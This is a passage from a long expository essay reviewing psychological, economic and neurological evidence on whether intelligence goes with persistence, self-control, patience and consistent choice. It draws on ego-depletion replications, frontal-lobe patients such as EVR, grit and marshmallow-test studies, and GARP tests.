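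If resisting temptation takes effort, people's capacity for it might run down with use. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes, and allowed some of them to eat only the radishes. These students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been free to eat the chocolate lasted about 19. Baumeister called the effect ego depletion. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests, the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

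The effect almost vanished when many laboratories tested it using a plan published in advance. In 2016 Martin Hagger, who had led that meta-analysis, and his colleagues reported an average effect of 0.04 across 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. Baumeister objected that the first task, spotting letters on a screen, had required little self-control. Kathleen Vohs, who had often worked with him on depletion, then led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06. The idea that a few minutes of restraint uses up a general store of willpower now has very little support, though people surely do get tired after hours of hard work.

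People who are good at self-control don't seem to rely much on restraint. In a 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, 205 adults in Germany used devices they carried to report several times a day what they desired and whether they were resisting it. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and spent less effort resisting. In 2017, Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht reported similar results from a study that followed 159 students through a semester. Students who met more temptations made less progress towards their goals, and how hard they tried to resist made no measurable difference.

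Such people may arrange their lives well, by studying in the library and not keeping biscuits at home. Or they may simply want biscuits less, and so have fewer conflicting goals to begin with. Both studies rely on self-reports and can't separate these possibilities. Either way, someone can look very consistent from outside without being unusually good at overruling impulses.

### Whether steep discounting is reasonable

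Discounting may also be a sound response to risk. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, points out that if a promised reward has only a 60% chance of arriving, its value should fall to 60%. When the danger of losing the reward is the same every day and the person knows what it is, this reasoning produces exponential discounting. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that it can produce hyperbolic discounting when the person doesn't know how great the danger is.

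Suppose a promise is equally likely to come from someone who always keeps their promises or from someone whose promises have a 50% chance of lapsing each month. The chance that the promise still stands is 75% after one month, 62.5% after two and 56% after three. The first month of waiting therefore removes a quarter of the promise's value, the second a sixth of what remains and the third a tenth, because the longer a promise has lasted, the more likely it is to have come from the reliable person. If the possible daily risks follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the value of a reward of size A after a delay of D days is exactly A / (1 + kD), the hyperbolic formula.

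This explains well why people are less bothered by a delay when it is far away, but not why they abandon their plans. The person in the earlier example planned thirty days ahead to wait for 100 rather than take 50. If both promises are still good when the thirty days are over, she has learned that the risk is probably low, and her k should fall from 0.1 to 0.025. The 100 is now worth 72.7 to her, so she waits as planned. Halevy makes the same point in general terms, and the 15 students whose impatience varied with the delay but who kept to their plans may have reasoned this way. They were 13% of his sample, and only about half of them were more impatient about the present.

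Reddinger (2025) found that present bias was far greater when the immediate consequence was certain than when it was risky. Workers in the experiment divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was imminent. Most experiments carry out only one randomly chosen decision, so their participants are never sure that a particular choice will count. If Reddinger's result holds up, the averages from those experiments underestimate present bias.

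Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson offered a different defence in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017). They imagine a chooser who is perfectly patient but whose estimates of future rewards are noisy. She knows that these estimates are unreliable, so she sensibly moves them towards the typical value, which Gabaix and Laibson set at zero. A reward really worth 100 might then seem worth 40 from fifteen days away. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the result is again the hyperbolic formula, with k equal to the noise variance added per day divided by the variance of rewards in general.

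Unlike Sozou's, this account does produce reversals. The person plans one thing when she sees her options dimly and does another when she sees them clearly. But she wouldn't want to bind herself, because she would expect her later judgement to be better. Noise alone therefore can't explain why people pay for commitment devices. It also doesn't convincingly explain the work experiments. Someone who has been transcribing text for several weeks knows how tedious it will be next Tuesday, and still asks for less of it when Tuesday comes.

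Noisy foresight is a more plausible explanation for decisions that people make only once or twice. At eighteen, the medical student can hardly tell how much she will enjoy operating at forty, so it may be reasonable for her to give that enjoyment little weight compared with a year with an orchestra. If this explanation is correct, intelligence would also directly help keep preferences constant, because people who forecast more accurately have less reason to discount. More intelligent people do tend to discount somewhat less.

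## Brain damage that spares intelligence but stops people pursuing goals

Unlike the correlation between intelligence and patience, brain damage can help show whether reasoning and pursuing goals are one ability or two that usually develop together. If someone still reasons well after an injury but can no longer manage their life, then reasoning well is not enough for pursuing goals.

Most of the relevant patients have damage to the frontal lobes, the large area of the brain behind the forehead. Fellows (2010) argues in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control* that self-control consists of simpler processes, which depend on particular parts of this area. The cases fit her view, because different patients fail at different points in pursuing a goal.

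### A high IQ and a failing life

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case, a patient called EVR, in 1985. He was a successful accountant whose personality began to change. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on both frontal lobes, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial frontal area, on the underside and inner surface of the lobes.

*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) summarizes what happened next. EVR returned to work after three months but soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a former colleague who had been fired. EVR lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him for being late and disorganized. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He wouldn't throw away dead houseplants or five broken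 television sets. He compared brands, prices and ways of paying at length before buying even a small item, and he could take hours to choose a restaurant.

EVR's test results did not show this. Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ was 108, where 100 is average. He also did well on a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning, which psychologists often use to detect frontal damage. His judgement about other people's problems was good too. An examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a man forced into cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve treatment.

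EVR still had goals. He was trying to persuade a woman he hoped to marry to fund a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. But he had lost the ability to choose sensibly among goals and among ways of reaching them. Eslinger and Damasio thought he still knew how to behave, but real situations no longer brought this knowledge to mind.

*Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes an outcome devaluation test in which patients ate one food until they had had enough of it, then kept choosing actions that earned more of it. They had learned normally which actions earned food, and they rated its pleasantness normally. Here too, the patients seem to have known what the food was now worth to them without using that knowledge to choose.

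### Failing at a list of errands

In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess reported on three people with frontal lobe damage from head injuries. All three had good IQ scores and did well on most standard tests, but they struggled to organize their daily lives. Shallice and Burgess therefore took them to a shopping street and gave them a list of errands.

Most of the errands were as simple as buying a loaf of bread. The patients also had to be at a particular place at a set time, and to find out four facts, such as the price of tomatoes, and post them on a card. They had to spend as little money as possible and could not enter a shop unless they bought something there. They worked less efficiently than healthy people, broke more rules and left more errands undone. One left a chemist's without the soap on her list because the shop didn't stock her favourite kind, although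 any soap would have done.

In a second test, held indoors, the patients had fifteen minutes to work on six tasks, such as doing sums and naming pictures, which was too little time to finish them all. The only difficulty was remembering to switch tasks so that all six got some attention. The patients could do the sums and name the pictures, but they tended to spend too long on some tasks and neglect others.

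Such patients may be worse at following a plan than at making one. A study in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* gave a version of the six-task test to a larger group. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe approached the test sensibly, but were more likely to break its rules as they went along. These patients also did badly on some of the standard tests, so they are weaker evidence than Shallice and Burgess's three patients that people can lose this ability while their intelligence stays intact.

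### Rules that people remember but don't follow

The psychologist John Duncan studied a simpler failure, which he called goal neglect. In his task, pairs of letters and numbers appear rapidly on a screen, side by side. The participant reads out only the letters on one side, and a symbol sometimes signals a switch to the other side. Some patients with frontal damage see the symbol but keep reading the same side, even though they can state the rule correctly before and after the task.

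Duncan linked this failure to a loss of fluid intelligence, even though the patients' intelligence seems intact, because healthy people with low fluid intelligence make the same mistake. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, whereas crystallized intelligence depends more on acquired knowledge. As *Binet's Error* explains, Duncan thinks the frontal lobes build and maintain the hierarchy of goals that a new problem requires, and that tests of fluid intelligence largely measure how well they do this. Many IQ tests also measure crystallized intelligence, so they can hide a frontal patient's loss of fluid intelligence.

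Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, found that goal neglect depends on how complicated the full instructions are, not on how much a person has to do at any one moment. Fluid intelligence was also more closely related to how well people followed complicated rules than to several ordinary measures of short-term memory. The proposed explanation, summarized in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities on goal neglect*, is that people turn instructions into a mental model of the task, and this model has limited room. When the instructions are too complicated, some of them drop out of the model, though the person can still recall them if asked.

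Goal neglect is therefore evidence that intelligence helps people follow several new rules at once, which is one part of pursuing a goal. It is weaker evidence about long-range goals, because a medical student, for example, has years to get used to her goal and can write down what she has to do next.

### People who do nothing unless prompted

In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who had almost stopped acting on their own initiative, a condition he called loss of psychic self-activation. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia*, such patients tend to stay in the same place all day without speaking. Many say their minds are empty. The damage is usually in the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that work closely with the frontal lobes.

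Prompting from another person can temporarily get these patients moving. Laplane and Bruno Dubois described a man who stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move. Some patients show no loss of cognitive ability, according to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*. Long-term studies have found little recovery in how much patients do on their own.

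The condition doesn't always leave a person's goals intact. Someone whose mind is empty may have no goal until somebody suggests one. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a different group of patients, who talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't get started. These patients show more clearly that a goal can survive without leading to action.

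Many researchers now explain apathy as a fault in weighing effort against reward. Suppose a woman expects a reward of 5 from seeing a friend, and getting ready takes an effort of 3. She goes because the reward is larger. If an illness reduces the reward she expects to 2, or makes the effort feel like 6, she stays at home, though she may understand her options as well as ever.

Campbell Le Heron and colleagues tested this account in 2018 by offering people with Parkinson's disease rewards for squeezing a handle with varying amounts of force. Apathetic patients turned down more offers than other patients did, mainly offers of small rewards. Medication that increases dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, had a different effect, making patients more willing to work hard for large rewards.

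A single sum is probably too simple an account. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* reports that damage to the inner part of the frontal lobes can make people more or less sensitive to reward, perhaps depending on exactly where the damage is. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a proposal by Richard Levy and Dubois that in the most severe form of apathy, people respond normally to a situation emotionally, but the link between a reward and the behaviour that would earn it is weak. If so, asking patients how much they would enjoy something would not reveal the problem.

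Drugs have reduced apathy in some trials. In 2013 Stéphane Thobois and colleagues reported a trial with 37 people with Parkinson's disease who had become apathetic after surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Over 12 weeks, apathy scores fell by about 35% in those who took piribedil, which imitates dopamine, and by 3% in those who took a placebo. Jacobo Mintzer and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2021, when they gave methylphenidate or a placebo to 200 people with Alzheimer's disease. After six months, the drug had reduced apathy by 1.25 points more than the placebo on a 12-point scale. Neither trial was designed to separate motivation from intelligence, but it seems unlikely that piribedil reduced apathy by improving people's reasoning.

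### Contradictory choices after frontal damage

EVR's choices were plainly bad for him, but that doesn't show that they contradicted each other. A few experiments have directly tested whether people with ventromedial damage make inconsistent choices. In 2007 Fellows and Farah reported that people with this damage were less consistent than others when choosing between foods, colours and famous people. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011), such patients chose between real foods. They violated GARP, the test of whether one utility function could explain all of someone's choices, more often than people without this damage.

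Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tried to find out what kind of inconsistency this was. Participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate and gambles. In one part of the experiment, each participant saw every pair of ten or eleven items once. The researchers ranked the items by how often that participant chose them, then counted how often the participant chose a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one.

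| Group | People | Choices against the person's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.9% |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.7% |

The first and last rates roughly matched those in earlier studies. But damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes had about the same effect as ventromedial damage, which the earlier studies had not found. The experimenters had also picked items close in value, so many of the contradictions were probably between things people liked about equally.

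Such contradictions can arise in two ways. A person may have cyclic preferences, reliably choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Or they may have a consistent ranking at any given moment but keep changing it. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues had people make some of the choices 15 times. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. So if P is the proportion of times a person makes a choice, and every choice comes from some ranking, then:

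P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

For example, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time, should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If they pick A over C only 10% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain their choices. If the first two figures are 60%, the third only has to be at least 20%.

Each of the 13 ventromedial patients took this test once for each kind of item, and none significantly failed it. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model to people's choices and reaction times, and found that the patients' decisions were more variable than those of either other group. They conclude that ventromedial damage makes preferences unstable but not irrational. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows had already suggested in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (2012) that such patients' values fluctuate from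 one choice to the next.

The conclusion is convincing but limited, because an erratic person could easily pass the test. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass, since 50% is well above the required 0%. The patients were not choosing at random, because most of them usually preferred the same items. But a ranking that keeps changing is not a stable set of goals. A person who pays to swap one item for another, then changes their mind and pays to swap back, loses money just as someone with cyclic preferences would.

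The evidence on constancy over time is mixed. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking during intertemporal choice* found that 12 patients with ventromedial damage discounted future money more steeply than 41 healthy people. Both groups became more patient when they imagined personal events that would happen around the time of the later reward. But in 2005, Fellows and Farah found no unusual discounting in such patients. Steep discounting also doesn't necessarily make people reverse their choices.

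Damage to this area can even improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with damage on both sides. In the study's game, people repeatedly chose one of two coloured squares, each with a 30% or 70% chance of winning, and then bet on the result. MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy participants, who won about £14 on average. He didn't choose the winning square significantly more often than they did, but he was better at betting more when he was likely to win. The size of the previous bet strongly influenced healthy participants' bets, but it influenced his less. MJ had also kept his job after his injury, yet he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu.

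### Whether the patients' intelligence was intact

The examiner in an IQ test states each problem, says when to begin, and moves on when the time is up, so the person taking the test is spared much of what pursuing a goal normally requires. During the test, EVR never had to decide which problem was worth solving or when to stop comparing answers, the decisions he found hardest outside the clinic. If intelligence includes the ability to make those decisions, his was badly damaged and the test didn't detect it.

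This objection is partly about how to define intelligence. If the definition includes choosing and managing one's own goals, then intelligent people pursue goals well by definition, and no patient could be a counterexample. EVR is still a good counterexample under the narrower definition of intelligence as the ability to learn, reason and solve new problems.

A more serious doubt is whether the patients had also lost some reasoning ability in the narrower sense. EVR's IQ was above average after surgery, but it might have been higher before the tumour. In 1995 Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie tested three patients with frontal lobe damage who had high scores on a conventional IQ test, and found that they scored at least 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence.

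Other tests are too easy to detect such a loss. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two patients who scored 35 and 34 out of 36 on a puzzle test of reasoning, about the same as healthy people. Even a healthy person who reasoned much better than these patients could have scored only one or two points higher.

In 2010 María Roca, Duncan and colleagues compared patients with frontal lobe damage to healthy people, adjusting for differences in fluid intelligence. Roca, Manes and colleagues later summarized the results in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (2014). Differences in fluid intelligence completely explained the patients' difficulties with some standard tests, including card sorting and listing words, but did not completely explain their difficulties with some other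 tasks. One of these, much like Shallice and Burgess's six tasks, required people to divide their time among several jobs in a hotel.

Even the first result is disputed. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory in Frontal Patients* found that frontal patients scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people in fluid intelligence, but 1.3 standard deviations below them at listing words. The word-listing deficit remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence.

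Brain damage can therefore separate intelligence from goal pursuit, but less completely than EVR's case suggests. Lower fluid intelligence may well explain why some patients ignore a rule they remember, but it is a much poorer explanation for why someone who can do each errand on a list can't finish the list.

### Why the cases can't show how often the two come apart

Neurologists are more likely to write about a brilliant man whose life fell apart than about a patient who declined in every way. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review several other patients who behaved much like EVR, but this doesn't tell us what proportion of people with similar damage behave this way.

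The patients in a study can be unrepresentative too. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* reports that one study had to leave out 78 patients, 60 of them because they couldn't cope with the tests and so had little or no data. Most of the 60 had very large areas of damage. Leaving out such patients makes frontal damage seem to spare intelligence more often than it does.

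Some people keep both their intelligence and their ability to pursue goals after serious brain damage. To treat a man known as KM for epilepsy, surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes on both sides. His IQ was 83 before the operation and 94 two months after it. Loring and Meador report that his behaviour improved, and that he later served in the army and had no trouble finding work. The removed tissue was already diseased and may have been disrupting the rest of his brain. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes another man whose frontal injury had little effect on his test scores, work or family life over nine years.

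Phineas Gage, a railway foreman, survived an iron rod passing through his frontal lobes in 1848. In 1868, his doctor, John Harlow, published a report that Gage made many plans and abandoned each of them almost at once. Until then, most American medical journals that mentioned Gage relied on another doctor, who thought Gage had recovered completely.

Adults such as EVR had decades to learn how to live before they were injured, so their cases don't show whether intelligence can develop in someone whose ability to manage goals was damaged from the start. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two patients who had frontal brain damage before they were sixteen months old. Both grew up with normal basic cognitive abilities, which suggests that intelligence can develop despite such damage, at least to some extent. But neither could hold down a job as an adult, and unlike EVR, they couldn't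 say how people ought to behave in social situations, presumably because they had never learned.

Two patients are enough to show that brain damage can stop people pursuing goals while sparing their intelligence. But no number of injured patients could show how closely intelligence and goal pursuit are linked in healthy people, because a head injury can destroy one part of the brain and leave nearby parts working. The ordinary causes of differences between people, such as genes, health and schooling, may affect many parts at once.

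## Persistence and ambition in people of similar intelligence

If genes, health and schooling improved people's reasoning and their drive together, more intelligent people would usually be more persistent and ambitious. Psychologists can check this in healthy people by testing their intelligence and measuring their drive separately. The main difficulty is that drive is much harder to measure than intelligence.

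### How psychologists measure drive

Most studies use questionnaires. The most common ones measure conscientiousness, a broad personality trait that includes being hard-working, organized and reliable. People rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them. Ambition questionnaires ask how much people want to get ahead. To measure self-control, researchers may ask adults about themselves, but for children they often ask parents and teachers. According to *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span*, these ratings often cover how well a child pays attention, persists with tasks and holds back inappropriate behaviour.

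Grit is a newer measure, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth and her colleagues defined in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Their questionnaire asks about perseverance of effort (working hard despite setbacks) and consistency of interest (not changing goals often), which correspond roughly to persistence and constancy over time.

Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017), in *Much Ado about Grit*, combined results from 88 samples with 66,807 people and found a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness, so the two are largely the same trait. They also found no good evidence that grit's two halves, perseverance and consistency of interests, form a single trait. In some studies the halves were almost unrelated, so a person can work hard at each pursuit but keep switching pursuits.

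People's answers to questionnaires also depend on whom they compare themselves with. A student at a demanding university may call herself lazy because her friends study more. If intelligent people tend to have hard-working friends, questionnaires will underestimate how driven they are.

### Whether more intelligent people are more driven

Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, combined hundreds of studies that measured both intelligence and personality. They adjusted the correlations upward to allow for imprecise tests. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one trait that the other accounts for. The last column uses each correlation to estimate how often the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also score higher on the trait, assuming both traits follow bell curves. This figure would be 50% if the traits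 were unrelated.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variance | More intelligent person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness overall | 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Self-control | 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Persistence | 0.04 | 0.2% | 51% |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 0.4% | 52% |
| Dependability | 0.16 | 2.6% | 55% |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 10% | 60% |

About 92% of the people in the calculation that makes industriousness look like an exception came from Project Talent, a huge survey of American high-school students in 1960. When Stanek and Ones left that survey out in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to 0.13, a shared variance of 1.7%. Even this may overstate the link between intelligence and hard work. In their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones describe industriousness as including competence and resourcefulness,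 and a clever student who does well with little effort has good reason to feel competent.

Fluid intelligence had a slight negative correlation with conscientiousness (−0.14). One proposed explanation is that people who find problems difficult compensate by being organized, while quicker people don't need to. This fits the results for neatness and order better than those for persistence, which was almost uncorrelated with fluid intelligence (0.03).

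If intelligence and persistence are unrelated, about one person in a hundred is in the top tenth for both, and just as many are in the top tenth for intelligence but the bottom tenth for persistence.

The result for ambition needs more caution, because wanting to get ahead is different from having a large goal. When the sociologist William Sewell and his colleagues studied Wisconsin high school seniors of 1957, those with higher test scores hoped for more prestigious occupations, partly because their teachers and parents encouraged them more. Intelligence may therefore make people's goals larger by changing what they and others think they can achieve, even if it doesn't make them want success more.

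### What persistence adds to intelligence

Duckworth and her colleagues argue that grit helps explain why some people achieve more than others of equal intelligence. Much of their evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where new cadets go through a gruelling summer of training. *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success* (Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues, 2019) analysed data on more than 10,000 cadets. Cognitive ability best predicted their academic and military grades, but traits such as grit and physical ability better predicted who would complete the summer training and who would graduate four years later.

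An earlier paper had exaggerated the effect. It reported that cadets with grit one standard deviation above average were 99% more likely to complete the training, although about 94% of all cadets completed it. Credé and colleagues point out that the paper had confused odds with probabilities. If the completion rate rises from 95% to 97.5%, the odds roughly double, from 19 to 1 to 39 to 1, but a cadet's chance of finishing rises by only 2.6%. The effect still isn't trivial, because the same change halves the number of cadets who drop out.

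Across the studies that Credé and colleagues combined, grit correlated only about 0.18 with academic performance, accounting for 3% of the variance. They cite a correlation of about 0.50 between cognitive ability and performance, which accounts for 25%. Perseverance predicted performance better than consistency of interest did, and it still helped predict academic performance after they controlled for conscientiousness.

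How grit compares with intelligence depends on what researchers count as success. *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* (2019) reports that, in a broad sample of German workers, cognitive ability was about three times as strongly related to income and occupational prestige as grit was, but grit was more strongly related to working overtime. We should expect roughly this pattern if grit measures effort and intelligence affects how much that effort achieves.

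Persistence can also be a disadvantage when someone has chosen the wrong method. Credé and colleagues discuss Albert Einstein, whom Duckworth's group had used as an example of grit. Einstein worked for years on general relativity, but he spent some of them on an approach based on a mathematical error. He overcame some obstacles only after asking better mathematicians for help. On a questionnaire about perseverance, the wasted years would count as much as the productive ones.

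### Self-control in childhood

The best-known evidence that self-control matters over a lifetime comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control several times between the ages of 3 and 11. In 2011 Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported that by age 32, 43% of the fifth with the least self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. Those with less self-control as children also had worse health and less money.

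These differences remained after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class. A later overview by the study's team, *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, ranks self-control above both as a predictor of adult health, wealth and crime. The claim that self-control predicts something beyond what IQ predicts is safer than the ranking, which depends on how well the researchers measured each trait.

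Self-control and IQ had a correlation of 0.44 in these children, a shared variance of 19%, which is far more than the questionnaire studies found. Some of this overlap may be due to the methods. A restless child may do badly on an IQ test because he stops paying attention, and a teacher may overestimate a clever child's self-control. But the ratings may also reflect a real connection that questionnaires don't detect.

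The marshmallow test measures self-control directly. In experiments that Walter Mischel began at Stanford University in the late 1960s, a preschool child could eat one treat immediately or wait alone with it to get more. A follow-up published in 1990 found a correlation of 0.57 between how long children had waited and their math scores on the SAT, a college admissions test. But that figure was based on only 35 children from the Stanford community.

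Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used data on 918 children who took a seven-minute version of the test at age four and a half. They focused on 552 children whose mothers had not completed college. The correlation between waiting and school achievement at 15 was 0.24. The association fell to 0.08 when they allowed for family background, home life and the children's abilities at two and three. It fell to 0.05, which could easily have been due to chance, when they also allowed for abilities and behaviour at the time of the test. Waiting time was almost unrelated to later behaviour problems.

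The children who waited the full seven minutes already had better vocabularies and were better at simple arithmetic, so much of what the test predicted was probably due to early intelligence and a better-off home. But if self-control helps a four-year-old to learn, adjusting for vocabulary and arithmetic removes part of its effect.

A child may also have good reasons not to wait. In 2013 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that children waited about 12 minutes if the adult had just kept a promise, but only 3 minutes if the adult had just broken one.

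The Dunedin ratings combined many people's impressions over eight years, so it isn't surprising that they predicted more than the marshmallow test did. *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, published by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues in 2020, compared the two approaches in 113 of Mischel's original children, who were by then in their late forties. Their waiting time at preschool had an average correlation of 0.02 with their wealth, education and similar outcomes. An index that added self-control questionnaires they completed at ages 17, 27 and 37 had a correlation of 0.19.

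### Equally able people with different ambitions

Another way to separate drive from intelligence is to see what a group of very able people do. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which identified gifted 12- and 13-year-olds by giving them the SAT, a test meant for students about to leave school.

In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants from the top 1% in mathematical ability, who were around fifty. About 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at large or well-known companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organizations. These rates are far above those of the general population, but more than 90% of the participants were in none of the three groups.

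They also differed greatly in how much they wanted to work. When asked how many hours a week they would work in their ideal job, some wanted well under 40 and others were willing to do more than 60. Over a thirty-year career, someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 does the equivalent of fifteen extra years of full-time work. But hours are an imperfect measure of drive. The men had averaged about 51 hours a week and the women about 40, and part of that difference may reflect who was expected to look after the children.

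They also pursued different careers, including science, business, law and the arts. The pattern of their abilities explains some of this variation. Those who had been better at mathematics than at verbal reasoning were more likely to obtain patents, and those with the opposite pattern were more likely to write books. Even within the top 1%, those with the highest scores were more likely to earn doctorates and patents.

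In 1992, the same research group surveyed 714 students who had recently begun graduate school at leading American science and engineering departments. Those who had become leaders in their fields 25 years later had wanted to work longer hours than the others, and had worked them. This is good evidence that drive makes a difference among people of similar ability, but by then success may also have given the leaders more reason to work.

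### Catharine Cox's study of eminent people

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published a study of 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. She and her colleagues estimated each person's IQ from records of what they had done when young, and rated 100 of the people on 67 traits, including persistence. The persistence ratings were very high, and Cox concluded that high intelligence with the greatest persistence leads to more eminence than the highest intelligence with somewhat less persistence.

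Her study is now mainly of historical interest. The IQ estimates depended on how many records had survived, so Copernicus, with few from his childhood, received a childhood IQ of only about 105. The biographers also knew how these lives had turned out, so they were likely to call successful people persistent when they might otherwise have called them stubborn.

Cox also studied only people who had become famous. To find out whether persistence leads to eminence, she would have needed to know how many equally persistent people remained obscure.

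### How choosing successful people distorts the evidence

Selecting people for their success can also change the apparent relationship between ability and drive. Suppose everyone scores 1, 2 or 3 on each, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the two are unrelated. A college admits anyone whose scores add up to at least 5, which means people with ability 2 and drive 3, people with ability 3 and drive 2, and people who score 3 on both. All the students with ability 2 have a drive of 3, but half of those with ability 3 have a drive of only 2. A researcher who studied only this college would wrongly conclude that intelligence reduces drive.

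The researcher would make the opposite mistake if they compared the admitted students with people whose scores add up to 3 or less and ignored everyone in between.

| People in the sample | Correlation between ability and drive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| Admitted students only | −0.5 |
| Admitted students and the lowest scorers | +0.5 |

Selection can also hide a real relationship. If each pairing of equal scores for ability and drive were four times as common as each pairing of unequal scores, the correlation would be 0.5 in the whole population but −0.2 among the admitted students.

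West Point is a likely real example. Duckworth and colleagues found that cadets with higher cognitive ability tended to have less grit and be less physically able. The academy considers applicants' academic records, leadership and fitness together, so an applicant with weaker test scores usually needs other strengths to get in. This could produce a negative correlation among cadets even if there is none among young people in general. The same effect can distort rankings of organizations, because the best-known ones have mostly been successful.

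The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth largely avoids this problem because it selected children for ability before they had careers. Ambitious families may still have been more likely to enter their children for the test, and successful participants may have been more willing to answer later surveys. Both would make the group look more driven than it was, so differences in drive among people this able may be even wider than the study shows.

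### How independent intelligence and drive are

The best estimate is that intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the differences among adults in persistence, self-control and ambition, as measured by questionnaires. Self-ratings are crude, so the true figure may well be higher. Even if the Dunedin figure of 19% held for everyone, the less intelligent of two randomly chosen people would still have more self-control in over a third of cases. These measures do not test whether people's choices are consistent, which may depend more on intelligence.

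A highly intelligent person may have very little drive, and a very driven person may have ordinary intelligence. This is evidence against the idea that drive automatically comes with the ability to reason. It is weaker evidence about much larger differences in intelligence, because the range among humans is fairly narrow compared with the gap between humans and other animals. People also inherit roughly the same basic drives, so comparing them can't show how driven an intelligent mind would be without those drives.

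## Whether more intelligent people choose more consistently

Someone with little drive can still choose without contradicting herself, so the weak link between intelligence and drive doesn't settle whether more intelligent people choose more consistently. Economists can study this by giving many people a GARP test, which checks whether one utility function could explain all of a person's choices, and comparing the scores with other facts about them.

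### Twenty-five choices in Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a survey panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts. Only one account would count, and each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, a computer picked one round at random, and the participant received 25 euro cents for each point won in it.

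A cautious person might split the points evenly every time, and a bold one might put them all in whichever account was cheaper. Both would satisfy GARP, which allows any attitude to risk as long as it is applied consistently.

The average efficiency index was 0.881, which on the usual reading means that people wasted about 12% of their budget. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659. About 23% of the real participants made no contradictory choices at all. Some groups did better than others:

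| Comparison | Difference in average index |
|---|---|
| Younger over older people | 0.051 |
| High over low income | 0.033 |
| High over low education | 0.026 |
| Men over women | 0.024 |

These gaps are small compared with the difference of 0.222 between the average participant and a random chooser.

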